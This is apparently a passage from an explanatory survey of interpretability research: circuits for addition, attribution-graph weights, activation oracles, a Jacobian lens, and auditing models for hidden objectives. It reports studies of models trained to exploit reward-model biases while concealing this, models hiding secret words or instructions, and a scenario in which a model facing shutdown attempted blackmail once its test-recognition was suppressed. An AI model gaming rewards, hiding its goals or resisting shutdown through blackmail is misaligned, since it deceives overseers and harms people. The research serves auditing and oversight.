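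To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the model's actual vector raised it by 8.34. An approximation using the same number of directions, chosen by a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13.

On this account, the model adds numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the first circle but only 3.6° apart on the second, so a small error in the angle matters much more on the second.

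In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with values from fitted sine and cosine formulas, the model did about 75% as well as with the real values.

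They could not find out how the MLPs build the helix for the sum. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

which require multiplication, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix also fits some other tasks less well. For multiplying by 1.5, patching in the helix raised the correct logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the standard statistical approximation.

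### What each account of addition captures

The two accounts fit together fairly well. The period-10 circle carries the same information as the last-digit path, and the line and the period-100 circle could supply the size estimates. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, and some of these features have grids that resemble those of the neurons in GPT-J.

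The helix describes the inputs and the result compactly and explains why the same method works for so many numbers. A list of lookup-table features would make each combination of digits look like a separate fact. But those features describe the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, and researchers can use them to choose what to change to disrupt only the last digit.

Neither account is complete. Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, which sines and cosines don't describe, while Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of their less important features are by-products of the periodic representation. The two teams also studied different models, which may use different methods for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in their other models, and they point out that models that split numbers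 into separate digits must need additional steps.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

The grids show what each feature does on every sum, but not how the features connect. For that, Ameisen and colleagues used global weights, which don't depend on the prompt. The global weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t ,$$

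where $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction to which $t$ responds. Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the activation of $s$ gives the part of the edge that stays at one token position. The part that passes through attention heads still varies with the prompt.

For addition, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 could show only the connection from the 6 + 9 feature. For refusals, global weights also showed that features for many specific kinds of harm feed into general features for harmful requests.

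Without such a restriction, interference makes the weights hard to read. A transcoder with 10 million features has about 50 trillion feature pairs. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Some unrelated features therefore have large weights between them by accident. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the features most strongly connected to one that promotes the names of games, many had no clear link to games.

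Their remedy multiplies each weight by the average activity of the source feature when the target feature is active. This reduces connections between features that are never active together to zero. For the games feature, it removed many unrelated connections but kept one from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The weighting can also exaggerate connections. Here are three invented ones:

| Global weight | Average activity of source when target is active | Weighted value |
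|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The new ranking correctly removes the first connection, which was interference. But it makes the third look four times as important as the second, although its global weight is a fiftieth of the second's. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so the new ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. As described earlier, it also misses suppression, such as the effect of familiar names on the "can't answer" features.

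### Merging graphs from many prompts

Researchers could instead trace many prompts and combine the graphs, but simply averaging them has similar problems. A connection that determines the answer on a few prompts can rank below one that contributes a little to every prompt. For example, a connection with a strength of 5 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the others averages 0.05, half the average of a connection with a strength of 0.1 on every prompt. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out.

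Because of feature splitting, the graphs may not contain the same features, as with the twelve "during" prompts. Averaging the graphs would then make one shared role look like several weak ones, unless someone had grouped the features first.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest comparing prompts from one family and ignoring the features all the prompts share, such as those that recognise a mathematics problem. This would make it easier to see why the answers differ, but it would leave out what the prompts have in common, which a general explanation also needs. The researchers say the ideal is a set of readable parts whose connections are valid on every prompt, and that their own graphs fall short because they are valid only locally.

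### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it would behave badly on any prompt, including ones nobody has tried. This is harder than explaining a known output. One traced example can show that a mechanism exists, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. But no number of harmless examples can show that a harmful mechanism is absent.

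In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how well people could audit a model with a problem that the researchers already knew about. They had trained the model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about supposed biases in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and exploited them while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

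Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The experiment shows that more access can help, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. It also didn't test whether attribution graphs would have been enough.

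It is also hard to know what to conclude when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit would detect half of such objectives without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%.$$

At a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to about 1.1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training, because researchers measure these rates on models in which they planted the problem. A clean result therefore justifies only a modest increase in confidence that the model is safe.

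### Better tracing or simpler tools?

Researchers could respond to these difficulties by improving the tracing methods. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training transcoders with both broad and narrow features, so that researchers can choose the level of detail for their question, and training them directly to respond to interventions as the original model does. The argument for continuing this work is that a mechanism can explain why a model will fail in a new situation, which a list of past outputs can't. Addition shows what such an explanation could look like, but even there, the researchers had to check every sum to correct their labels, and they can't check every relevant input for features such as those for refusal.

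Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged tools by whether they help with practical tasks. In March 2025, it reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike their training examples, and it then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Late that year, it set out what it called a pragmatic programme, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, measure progress on a concrete task and try simple methods first.

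In the MIB benchmark, too, sparse autoencoder features were no better than a model's ordinary dimensions for finding where it stores a concept. These results measure how well features detect or locate a concept, and features that do this poorly might still help trace a computation. An ordinary probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. The value of a research programme based on practical tasks depends on how closely those tasks resemble the problems that matter.

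### Asking a second model about the activity

Some researchers skip the mechanism and ask what information a model's internal activity contains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. The researchers insert an activity vector $\mathbf{v}$ at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt by changing the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ there to

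$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|} .$$

This gives the inserted vector the same length as the one already there. The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden instruction or about the text, such as whether a review was positive. In others, it predicted the words before or after the point the activity came from. Training took 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

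The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One group of models was trained to help users guess a word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. On another task, where the models were trained to follow coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internal activity.

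They matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of the four. The strongest competitor on the secret-keeping tasks needed no access to the model's internals and worked by making the model continue the user's message from an opening such as "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting detected invented answers well, so an oracle may not be worth the trouble for that task.

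An oracle can give a right answer for the wrong reason. It might reconstruct the original text from the model's activity and then answer as any reader of that text would. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper proposes partial improvements, including better training conversations and using activity from several layers and token positions, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest gains.

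To rule out reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle the model's activity on a prompt containing only a person's name. Any correct answer about the person's favourite food had to come from what the model had learned. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only some of what the models had learned.

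The researchers say that their oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached its answer or how the original model used the information. An auditor can use the answer as a lead but still has to check it.

### Reading the words a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to read activity without training a second model. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same or a later token, and average this over a thousand prompts:

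$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying an activity vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, it is the same for every prompt, unlike the edges of an attribution graph.

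When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers also split the activity for various concepts into a part made of a few lens directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

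They also used the lens on the model from the hidden-objective experiment. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared there for a model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and these two appeared alongside ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". The result shows that the objective left a trace, but not that an auditor who didn't know about the objective would have noticed it.

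Another experiment tested whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised a test. In an invented scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. In 180 normal runs, the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens of this kind, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

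Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If models reason with representations of things they might say, teaching a model what to say when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond to interruptions with reflections on honesty. On uninterrupted tasks where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on those directions. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

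The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. It doesn't show how those concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the model combined them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly meaningless, and some later lists are also hard to interpret. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, which falls well short of an independent test of the auditing results.

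The lens may also miss the behaviour auditors most want to find. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do much of their routine processing without the representations the lens detects, and they warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might not need them either. They can't yet predict which tasks will use these representations.
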